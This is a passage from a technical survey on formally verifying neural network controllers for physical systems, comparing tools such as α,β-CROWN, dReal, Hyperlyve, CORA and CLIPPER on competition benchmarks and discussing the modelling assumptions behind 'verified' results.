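The formula contains the controller once and V twice, once at the current state and once at the next state, which is computed from the controller and plant. Wu and colleagues found that dReal scales poorly in this setting. They encode both networks as a mixed-integer linear program and enclose the plant between piecewise linear bounds. Since the solver is slow, the method first searches for counterexamples by following gradients and calls the solver only when that search finds none.

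Wu and colleagues tested their method on four systems. On a path-tracking task, it was about ten times faster than earlier neural Lyapunov methods and certified a region of attraction about ten times larger. The earlier methods were designed for continuous time, so the comparison favours the new one. They report that theirs is the first automated method to produce a provably stable controller for a cart-pole and a planar vertical-takeoff aircraft.

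α,β-CROWN can check the same kind of condition without encoding the networks exactly. The box-and-level condition above comes from 2024 work by Yang and colleagues on Lyapunov-stable neural control, which Li and colleagues build on. In this line of work, training matters as much as verification. Li and colleagues criticize the counterexample loop because it typically needs a specially designed starting point and can end with networks that are hard to verify. A network can satisfy the condition at every state by such a thin margin that the verifier has to split the region into a huge number of boxes.

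Their alternative is certified training, which puts the verifier's bounds into the training objective. Unlike dReal, this verifier provides linear bounds that are differentiable in the network's weights, so gradient descent can push the worst-case bound in each box towards the safe side. If this fails for a box, the training procedure splits it. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

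### dReal against α,β-CROWN

Li and colleagues say in their 2026 tutorial that α,β-CROWN handles many of the problems that dReal solves and scales much better. Their tool accepts scripts written for dReal once one import line is changed. The tutorial gives no timings for the two solvers, but four of its five authors compared them directly in a 2025 paper. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* reports that verification of continuous-time systems was up to 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal.

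A less one-sided picture comes from a set of timings from November 2026 by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, who ran three rival tools alongside their own. FOSSIL 2.0 learns networks with squared activations, which amount to polynomials, and checks them with dReal. LyZNet combines a quadratic function with a neural one and also uses dReal. The remaining rival is the two-stage method from the 2025 paper, which uses α,β-CROWN. Times are in seconds for the whole procedure, with a limit of one hour:

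| System | State variables | FOSSIL (dReal) | LyZNet (dReal) | Two-stage method (α,β-CROWN) | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
| Same, wider domain | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm, neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | failed | 3,194 |
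| Epidemic model | 5 | 112 | not run | not run | 10 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

LyZNet took less time than the two-stage α,β-CROWN method on every system in the table that LyZNet finished. This does not contradict the large verification speed-ups reported in 2025, because each tool trained its own function and the two-stage method used larger ones, with 64 neurons per layer against LyZNet's 16 on the Lorenz system. The two-stage method also spent more than half of its time estimating the region of attraction before α,β-CROWN started. The timings show only that, on small systems, a whole procedure built on dReal can finish sooner than one built on α,β-CROWN.

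The tools also prove different things. Yarbrough and colleagues report that the hole around the equilibrium has a radius of about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL, 10⁻² for LyZNet, 0.1 for the two-stage method after rescaling, and 10⁻⁶ for Hyperlyve. LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction, while FOSSIL and Hyperlyve check the conditions on a whole box. Yarbrough and colleagues count the box as a larger certified volume, but this overstates the result because a trajectory can leave the box. For example, the polynomial system has dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, so at the corner (10, 10) of its smaller domain, x₁ increases at a rate of 90 and the state leaves immediately. The check proves only that the largest sublevel set inside the box is a region of attraction.

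### Hyperlyve: one linear piece at a time

Hyperlyve restricts V to ReLU networks, whose neurons divide the state space into polytopes. Within each polytope, V is a linear function plus a constant. Such a function has its minimum at a corner, so V is positive if it is positive at every corner except the equilibrium. The gradient of V is also constant within each polytope, so the plant dynamics f are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition ∇V · f(x) < 0. A verifier that handles the whole condition at once has to approximate V and f together, which gives looser bounds.

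The function V = |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two linear pieces. For the plant dx/dt = −x³, the condition is −x³ < 0 where x > 0 and the gradient is 1, and x³ < 0 where x < 0 and the gradient is −1. With p variables, the function |x₁| + … + |x_p| has 2p neurons but 2^p pieces, so the number of pieces limits the method.

Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) presented the first version of *Hyperlyve* in May, for networks with one hidden layer. They compared it with α,β-CROWN under a two-hour time limit. On a faulty 10-neuron function for a two-variable oscillator, Hyperlyve found 20 counterexamples in 1.8 seconds, while α,β-CROWN timed out. On a function with 80 neurons and 876,655 pieces for a four-variable system, Hyperlyve returned "verified" after 25 minutes, and α,β-CROWN timed out again.

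The "verified" answer was not a proof, however, because this version searched for the largest value of ∇V · f in each piece with an optimizer that samples points, which is certain to find the maximum only as the samples become infinitely dense. α,β-CROWN was attempting a harder task than this sampling search. The counterexamples are still reliable, since anyone can check one by evaluating the condition at that point.

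The November version replaced the optimizer with branch and bound on rigorous linear bounds, and it accepts networks with several layers. Yarbrough and colleagues also gave α,β-CROWN the same finished Lyapunov functions, with a limit of one hour:

| System | α,β-CROWN, seconds | Hyperlyve, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 10 | 3 |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 15 | 7 |
| Lorenz system | 33 | 12 |
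| Epidemic model, 5 variables | 140 | 3 |
| Epidemic model, 7 to 10 variables | timeout | 3 |
| Robot arm, neural controller | timeout | 143 |

α,β-CROWN had a data-centre graphics card, while Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor. For a robot-arm function that was almost valid, α,β-CROWN needed 3,160 seconds to find a counterexample and Hyperlyve needed 13. Vibecheck, which came second to α,β-CROWN in the 2026 network verification competition, timed out on the robot arm too, but beat Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system.

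Hyperlyve's developers ran all of these comparisons on functions from their own training loop. They tried more than one setting for α,β-CROWN and reported the faster one. But they required the hole around the equilibrium to be only 10⁻⁶, far smaller than in the two-stage method. The functions decrease very little that close to the equilibrium, which may explain part of the gap.

Hyperlyve requires a continuous-time closed loop with continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU controllers and mode switches. The controllers in the tests use tanh. Hyperlyve's main advantage would also shrink in discrete time, because x and x' usually lie in different pieces of V, so the tool would have to handle pairs of pieces.

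### Proving a safe envelope first

Every certificate so far puts the plant and the network into one condition. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* separates them:

1. An engineer writes a control envelope, which permits a range of actions in each state, and proves that the plant stays safe forever whichever permitted action the controller takes. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for hybrid systems, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it.
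2. Software turns the envelope into a formula that says which actions it permits in which states.
3. A network verifier checks that the network's output satisfies this formula in every state of the proof's invariant set.

In the two-mode example, the envelope could permit every control input that puts the next state in [−1, 1]. The proof that this keeps the system safe does not depend on the network. The verifier only has to show that N(x) is a permitted input for every x in [−1, 1], and only this check has to run again after the network is retrained.

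For adaptive cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits coasting or accelerating only when the distance and relative speed satisfy certain inequalities. The controller acts at least once every T seconds, and the proof covers the motion between actions so, unlike the continuous-time certificates above, it applies to a sampled controller.

The formulas usually contain polynomials, while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. The Mosaic algorithm encloses the polynomials between OVERT's piecewise linear bounds and passes the resulting linear problems to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks the original polynomials there with an SMT solver. Since the network is a known linear function in that region, the solver's formula needs only one variable per network input.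 The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. It also avoids duplicate work, producing about 19,000 queries for the aircraft problem, which naive rewriting could split into up to 39 trillion.

The aircraft networks have 270 ReLUs each, and the analysis assumes an intruder in level flight. It covers eight networks, each for a different previous advisory. For "do not climb" and "do not descend", the analysis proved in about 20 minutes each that the network's next advisory never leads to a collision from any state in the invariant set. For "do not climb", the linear bounds alone left false alarms, and the exact check was needed to remove them. The other six networks were unsafe. In one encounter, the pilot has been told to climb, the network then advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Listing every unsafe region took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network,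 though the first counterexample sometimes appeared within minutes.

Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS is consistent with this. They analyzed different networks, and their encounters all begin 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The envelope method starts from every state in the invariant set, with as little as six seconds left, including states that earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft from reaching.

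On cruise control, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its failures. It also found that an airship controller with very good average performance in simulated wind was unsafe in large parts of its state space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The method requires an existing envelope. Earlier research had supplied one for collision avoidance and cruise control, but a new plant needs a new proof, which may require an expert. An envelope can also be stricter than necessary, so a safe network may fail the check.

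## How large a system the tools can handle

Most of the certificates in the previous section covered systems with two to ten state variables. For proofs over a finite horizon, the 2026 competition is a good guide to size because Sasaki and colleagues ran all four tools on the same server. The table shows the seconds each "verified" answer took. It omits VerticalCAS, two easy TORA variants, and two systems that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all falsified, an airplane and a second double pendulum.

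| Benchmark | State variables | Uncertain at the start | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
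| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | 40 | unknown | no entry | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller start | unknown | no entry |

immrax attempted six instances and verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds. It treats the network as reacting continuously, though, which changes some verdicts.

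### Network size

No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers for standalone networks can handle some larger ones. Network size explains little of the difference between results in the table. All three tools verified the Unicycle controller, which has 500 neurons, in 7 to 11 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour for the quadrotor's controller, which has only 192.

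A closed-loop tool has to bound the network's output again at every control step, over a set of states that already includes the errors from earlier steps. Even a small network is hard to bound tightly over a wide set, and a loose bound makes the next set wider. The competition has no benchmark with a network a thousand times larger, so there is no evidence from it that such a network would be just as easy to handle.

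### Width of the starting set

The quadrotor is the only system with 12 state variables that any tool verified. (The airplane also has 12, but it was falsified, which takes only one bad trajectory.) The quadrotor's three position and three velocity variables can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of the six variables, which has a trillionth of the volume.

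The number of state variables is not the main difficulty here. The attitude benchmark models a rotating rigid body with six variables, all uncertain at the start, and every tool in the table verified it within eight seconds. But each variable starts within a range of only 0.01, compared with 0.8 for the quadrotor.

Splitting the starting set helps because the error of an enclosure shrinks faster than the set. For the update x' = x − 0.5x² from the section on Flow*, the first-order remainder is 0.125 wide when x covers [0, 1] and 0.031 wide on each half. This error scales with the square of the interval's width, so cutting the interval into ten parts reduces it to a hundredth on each part. That takes ten runs with one uncertain variable, but cutting the ranges of n variables into k parts each gives kⁿ boxes, or a million runs for k = 10 and n = 6.

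CROWN-Reach limited the number of boxes to 1,024 by dividing each of the three position ranges into eight parts and one velocity range into two, and leaving the other two velocity ranges whole. Dividing all six ranges into eight would have given 262,144 boxes and taken about ten days at the same rate. JuliaReach needed 9.5 seconds for its small box. Covering the full starting set would require a trillion boxes of that size, which would take about 300,000 years to process one after another.

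These running times depend on the method. CORA is about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on this benchmark because its polynomial zonotopes preserve dependencies between variables. The comparison may understate CROWN-Reach's speed, since CROWN-Reach can use a graphics card to bound the network, and the server's published specification lists a 64-core processor but no graphics card.

### Many steps and thin margins

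The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so its ten-second specification covers 500 control steps, ten times as many as any other benchmark in the table. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools fail on it. If an enclosure's error grows by 2% per step, it is 2.7 times as large after 50 steps and 20,000 times as large after 500.

The target is also very small. The cart starts within 0.1 of the centre and has to end within 0.001 of it, so an enclosure that stops shrinking too early fails whatever the number of steps. One benchmark is not enough to separate the two causes. CORA's proof covers about 2.6% of the starting volume. Covering the whole set would take 81 boxes of that size, or about five hours at 227 seconds each. That is feasible, but the outer boxes start farther from the balanced position and may be harder to verify.

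Spacecraft docking looks easy by comparison, with four state variables and a linear plant. The spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

This constraint is the only nonlinear one in the competition, because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. Sasaki and colleagues say this is why the benchmark remains unsolved.

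Another possible reason for the failures is that the starting set lies close to the speed limit. It includes a spacecraft at distance 99 with a speed of 0.396, where the limit is 0.403. The margin is less than 2% before the first control step, so even a slightly loose enclosure breaks the limit. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear constraint after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a much larger margin. CORA's enclosure grows too large to be useful. The shape of the constraint may add to the difficulty, but loose enclosures and a thin margin would be enough to explain the failures.

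### CLIPPER's comparison in discrete time

Except for VerticalCAS, the competition's results are for continuous-time plants. Akinwande and colleagues, who developed CLIPPER, converted nine of the 12 benchmarks to discrete time with forward Euler integration and ran six tools on the resulting 12 instances. For the four instances whose specifications are false in discrete time, they count a tool as successful if it computes a reachable set.

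| Tool | Solved, of 12 | Proved, of the 8 not known to be false |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

CLIPPER proved only one more instance than CORA, attitude control. CLIPPER was the fastest tool on six instances, while CORA produced the smallest final set on six. No tool proved the quadrotor or docking specifications.

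Akinwande and colleagues took more care than most such comparisons do: they checked their settings for the rival tools against those tools' own competition scripts, and reran CORA after finding its settings too generic. But the instances come only from benchmarks that CLIPPER supports, which leaves out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and the cart-pole. CROWN-Reach also has no discrete-time mode, so they replaced its Flow* integration with the Euler update. This change may be the main reason CROWN-Reach verified only one instance here, since in the competition it verified the continuous-time versions of seven of the eight instances in the last column.

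CORA's failure on attitude control has been attributed to its set representation, which requires more computation as the number of state variables grows. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA verified the continuous-time version in five seconds and the quadrotor, a larger system, in 33 seconds.

### Progress since 2019

The first contest, described in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), had three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five benchmarks. On average, each tool verified fewer than two of the benchmarks, according to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). By 2024 the contest had 12 harder benchmarks, and CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 22 instances it attempted.

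Progress has since slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. NNV then dropped out, and the four remaining tools solved essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025. CROWN-Reach's verdicts have not changed on any instance since 2024, and its quadrotor run took the same time to within a second. However, CORA now uses repeated splitting to verify the standard navigation controller, which it could not verify in 2024.

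The largest speed-ups in 2026 came from JuliaReach, whose time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. It took 25 minutes in 2024, so part of the improvement reverses a slowdown that the Julia compiler caused.

Developers also tune their tools to each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and an engineer with a new system would have to find such settings first. In 2024 the organisers wanted to add a round with unseen benchmarks and no tuning, and planned to include plants modelled as hybrid automata, which they expected to be very challenging for the tools. The 2026 benchmarks include neither, and VerticalCAS is still the only one that switches modes. The competition results are therefore almost no guide to what size is feasible for a neural controller on a plant with many modes.

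### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make verification easier. It has two controllers for a robot that must drive around an obstacle to reach a goal, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The developers trained the standard controller with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. For the robust controller, they represented each state as a small set and adjusted the weights using the outputs for the whole set.

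CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust controller, as did NNV in 2024. In the discrete-time comparison, CLIPPER took 865 seconds for the standard controller and 106 for the robust one, while CORA took 265 and 7.4 seconds.

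Tools with very different methods all benefit, so the gain is not specific to one tool. It probably arises because set-based training penalises networks whose output changes sharply within a small set, and such networks are also hard to enclose. The estimate of the gain's size comes from a single pair of controllers, though OvertPoly's drop from 562 seconds to 2 on a retrained TORA controller is of the same order. Sasaki and colleagues do not compare how well the two navigation controllers drive, so it is unclear whether set-based training worsens performance.

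### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining after a failed proof can introduce new failures elsewhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed proof to change only the actions that caused it. Their method, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. It computes reachable boxes forwards until some box leads to an unsafe state.
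2. It searches for a different action in that box. If no action avoids the danger, it goes back one control step and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It repeats this, if necessary, back to the start.
3. A constraint solver combines the repairs into one controller that stays close to the original.
4. The forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the repair affects.

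Going back is essential because the mistake may come long before the violation. For example, a car already moving too fast to stop in time has no safe action left.

The method needs a controller that divides the state space into cells and takes one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use Boolean circuits that gradient descent can train. The tool does not have to bound a network's output inside a cell, and it can change one cell's action without affecting the others. In an ordinary network, changing one weight can alter the output almost everywhere.

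On a cruise-control problem with two state variables, ReachECO repaired and certified five controllers for unlimited time in an average of 19 seconds, given only the definition of a collision. It took two seconds when also given the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained ordinary ReLU networks on their failures and checked them with NCubeV, the verifier behind the envelope method in the previous section. This took 1,760 seconds on average, even though NCubeV was also given that set.

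Another test used the navigation robot's equations of motion. The original controller caused no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. Those cells may have contained rare failures that the simulations missed, or the analysis may have raised false alarms. Kresse and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct, and the answer does not affect certification.

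Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for the competition's docking problem. For the one that needed the most work, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. This does not solve the competition's instance, whose controller is an ordinary tanh network, but it suggests that replacing the controller can be easier than improving the tool. They tested no system with more than four state variables, and they name higher dimensions as the most important remaining challenge.

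### What graphics cards can and cannot buy

On the original TORA controller, CLIPPER, which runs on a graphics card, took 0.7 seconds, while OvertPoly with its mixed-integer solver took 562. On Unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and OvertPoly took 3,941. The hardware accounts for only part of the speedup, because CLIPPER also no longer uses an exact encoding of the network.

Splitting the range of each of n uncertain variables into k parts produces kⁿ boxes, so faster hardware helps little when n is large. With six uncertain variables, a machine that is a thousand times faster can cut each range into only about 3.2 times as many parts in the same time, because 3.2⁶ is roughly 1,000. With 12, the factor is 1.8. Tight enclosures reduce the number of boxes the tool needs, so they matter more as the number of uncertain variables grows. CORA's quadrotor result is an example.

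### Cameras in the loop

A controller that takes camera images has thousands of inputs, and no equation gives the image from the system's state. One way around both problems is to use a second network, called a surrogate, to generate an artificial image from the state and a few random numbers. The surrogate and controller together form one network with few inputs, which a tool can analyse like any other.

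Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) did this for an emergency braking system, as Akinwande and colleagues recount. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance to a stopped obstacle, and the plant is linear. The surrogate takes as input the distance and four random numbers, which change at every control step. The controller acts 20 times a second and must stop the car before it hits the obstacle.

Cai, Fan and Bak divided the state space into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from each to find unsafe ones. For the rest, they chained several control steps into one large network and bounded its output with α,β-CROWN. Longer chains let them decide more cells, but they could chain at most three steps, which left 3,868 cells undecided after 374 GPU-hours.

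Akinwande and colleagues used CLIPPER on the undecided cells and settled 1,116 of them. Of these, 1,105 needed no network analysis because the obstacle is far enough away that drag slows the car enough even if the controller never brakes. Only the other 11 depended on CLIPPER's analysis of the network. The experiments took 120 GPU-hours, and 2,752 cells remain undecided.

The braking system has only two state variables, so the network is the limiting factor, whereas in the competition benchmarks the plant causes most of the difficulty. The proofs apply to the surrogate's images, not to a real camera's.

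### Grids and samples instead of sets

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume a fixed bound on the error in the perception network's state estimate instead of modeling the images. They then check whether any errors within that bound could make the system fail.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes a value V(x, t) at every point of a grid over the state space. V is the system's smallest distance from the failure set between time t and the horizon T if every error is as harmful as possible, and distances inside the failure set are negative. At time T, V is the current distance. The solver works backwards from there in small time steps, using the slope of V to find the most harmful error at each point. States where V is positive at the start time are safe.

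The grid can represent a set of any shape, so there is no wrapping effect. Lin and colleagues compared the method with NNV on a rover that has three state variables and a controller with two layers of 128 neurons. Both tools computed the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under half a minute on a graphics card, including the time α,β-CROWN needed to bound the controller.

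The disadvantage is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables require a million points, and the quadrotor's 12 would require 10²⁴. Splitting a starting set also produces exponentially many pieces, kⁿ, but n counts only the uncertain variables.

The guarantees that Lin and colleagues describe as formal are weaker than those of a sound enclosure. A numerical solution on a grid is an approximation that becomes exact only as the grid becomes infinitely fine. The error bounds for perception may also come from tests. In a second case study, an aircraft has to stay on the runway while taxiing, using a network that estimates its position from camera images. The analysis found the aircraft safe for error bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors on a set of simulated test images, but the remaining errors in that set were larger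 than the bounds.

GoTube, which entered the competition only in 2024, gives a statistical guarantee. It solves an optimisation problem over the starting states to compute a tube that contains all the system's trajectories with a confidence the user chooses. Errors do not carry over from one time step to the next, so long horizons are much less of a problem. GoTube verified the full cart-pole benchmark in 40 seconds and the full quadrotor benchmark in 8. For docking, it too had to halve the width of the starting set.

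The confidence level was 90%, so one or two of GoTube's 16 successful verifications could be wrong without contradicting its guarantee. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the results impressive but doubt that it is fair to compare them with those of sound tools. The cart-pole result is still useful evidence that the specification probably holds and that the other tools failed because their enclosures were too loose.

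Simple random sampling does worse when the danger comes from an unlucky sequence of errors. For another version of the rover, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random perception errors and missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found.

### Networks on real robots and vehicles

Some controllers on real robots are no larger than those in the competition. Swift, a system that beat human champions at drone racing in 2023, chooses its commands with a network with two layers of 128 neurons each. Swift relies on separate perception software to estimate the drone's state, so a proof about the network would cover only part of the system.

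Models that go directly from camera images to actions are far larger. OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the docking controller, which has two layers of 256 neurons and about 68,000 parameters. No tool has verified even the docking controller for its full starting set.

Reachability analysis can already run on board a vehicle if the problem is small enough. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors, each with a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer. Each drone repeatedly computes a box containing its possible positions and velocities over the next four seconds and sends it to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones act to avoid a collision.

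One check takes about half a second, most of it for the radio transmission. The method is this fast because the starting set is only the drone's current state plus the GPS error, and because a simple model of motion replaces the controller. The analysis includes no neural network.

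## What a "verified" answer rests on

The drones' boxes contain their real positions only if the GPS error stays within the bound that the analysis assumes. Every "verified" answer depends on assumptions like this one. To conclude from it that the deployed system is safe, one needs five of them:

1. The equations allow everything the real machine can do.
2. The model treats time as the machine does.
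3. The network in the machine computes what the network in the proof computes.
4. The tool has no error that affects the answer.
5. The property and the starting set capture what safety means in use.

### The equations and the machine

The usual protection against model error is a disturbance term. In the two-mode example, [−1, 1] stays invariant under a shift of up to 0.2 per step. Suppose the actuator fails completely above 0.6. The next state is then x instead of 0.8x, an error of at most 0.2, so the proof still holds. If the actuator is wired backwards, the next state is 1.2x, and the system gets from 1 to 1.44 in two steps, which is unsafe.

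Finding the bound is difficult. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) models the plant with a neural network plus an error term, and assumes that an upper bound on the error is given. Engineers can estimate one by comparing the model with recorded runs, a form of conformance checking, but the largest recorded error may not be the largest possible. A "verified" answer also depends on how the disturbance is allowed to vary. The Unicycle benchmark has a disturbance of up to 0.0001 on the acceleration. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its "verified" answer does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

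Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer a real F1/10 car, a small autonomous racer, through hallways with right-angle turns. The networks' only input came from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of its rays. The property to be verified was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. Verisig verified seven of the twelve networks that used 21 rays, and ran out of time or crashed on the other five.

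Ivanov and colleagues then used each of the twelve controllers to drive a car ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without covers. They had trained the controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3.

| Training | Verisig's result | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
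|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | verified | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | not verified | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | verified | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | not verified | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A LiDAR ray can bounce away from a reflective surface, and the LiDAR then reports no obstacle in that direction. The model did not include such rays, and they caused crashes in 18 of 20 runs with two networks that had valid proofs.

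With the reflective surfaces covered, verified networks were safe in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%. These results support the claim that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate without reflections, but not Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in those conditions. In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm predicted the outcome much better than Verisig's verdict did. The proofs did contain a hint of this difference between algorithms. Verisig had to cut the starting range into 2-millimetre pieces for the two DDPG networks but could use 5-millimetre pieces for the TD3 ones, which suggests that the DDPG networks were more sensitive to their inputs.

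A disturbance term could not usefully have covered the reflections. A reflected ray reads 5 metres, the maximum range in the 2019 study, even if the wall is 1 metre away. A bound wide enough for that would let every ray read 5 metres all the time, and no controller can steer on such data. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniform noise to every ray in a model of the same car, which is reasonable only for ordinary measurement error. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) classes the reflections as adversarial noise. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation with a narrower fault model, in which five rays were missing near the corner. One verified DDPG network was safe in only 24% of the simulated runs. The group could not train a network that coped with these faults, so they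 had no controller to verify under this model.

Another option is a runtime monitor, which compares each measurement with what the model allows and switches to a simple backup controller when they disagree. In the hallway, the monitor would need the car's position from another sensor to detect a 5-metre reading where the model predicts 1 metre. The backup, probably braking, would have to be safe from wherever the car is when it takes over. That is a weaker claim than the model being right, but it needs its own proof.

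### Sampling, holding and Euler steps

A discrete-time proof covers only the sampling instants. A ball thrown upwards at 4.9 metres per second returns to the hand after one second. If its height above the hand is sampled once per second, both samples are zero, although the ball rose 1.2 metres between them. If the state never moves faster than some speed M, then to rule out a violation between samples it is enough to prove that the sampled states stay more than M times half the sampling period away from the unsafe set, because every moment lies within half a period of a sample. Otherwise the proof needs a flowpipe for the motion between samples.

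The discrete-time equations can also be wrong at the sample times themselves. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on Euler versions of the competition's benchmarks, and some verdicts changed in those versions. The starting sets, targets and control periods below are the same in both publications. The middle column gives immrax's results.

| Benchmark | Continuous plant, sampled controller | Continuous plant, continuous controller | Euler version |
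|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified | verified | verified |
| TORA, tanh controller | verified | verified | does not hold |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | verified | verified | does not hold |
| Single pendulum | verified | falsified | does not hold |
| Attitude control | verified | unclear | verified |

TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. For these two controllers, the cart has to reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6 within five seconds, or ten control steps. Apart from the weight's small influence, the cart swings with constant amplitude. An Euler step of length δ multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²), so ten steps with δ = 0.5 multiply it by 3.05. In the position-velocity plane, the whole target lies within 0.93 of the origin. After ten Euler steps the state is at least 1.7 from the origin, whatever the weight does, and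 it misses the target at every earlier step too. No controller could satisfy the Euler version, so its failure gives no information about these two networks. With 100 Euler steps per control step, the amplitude would grow by only about 1% in five seconds.

In the third TORA instance, which uses the ReLU controller, all four variables describing the cart and the weight must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 one-second steps. Akinwande and colleagues report that five of their six tools proved this for the Euler version, but the property is false for the system as printed. A cart that starts at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65 moves in one-second Euler steps to (0, −1.3), then (−1.3, −1.3), then (−2.6, 0). The weight can change that last position by at most 0.3, and every other allowed start also leads to a position below −2. All the tools used the same definition of the plant, so the most likely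 explanation is that the experiments used a shorter step than the paper gives, in which case the proofs would be valid for a different system from the one printed.

The pendulum has little margin. It can start at an angle of 1.175 radians, moving outwards, and must be below 1 radian half a second later. Each Euler step uses the velocity from the start of the step, so under constant acceleration the simulated pendulum covers only 90% of the distance it should in ten steps. It therefore arrives slightly late, which is probably enough to reverse the verdict. With continuous feedback, a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set also misses the deadline. The real controller samples every 0.05 seconds, so the first column applies to it.

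immrax's result on attitude control is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues contradict themselves. Their table lists the instance as falsified, and the text next to it says that immrax verified it. Their closing discussion names attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome, which favours "falsified".

Euler integration is harmless when it is part of the controller. The gradient-descent controllers of Le and colleagues predict the future with Euler steps of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The deployed program uses the same approximation, so the proof has to reproduce it, including its errors.

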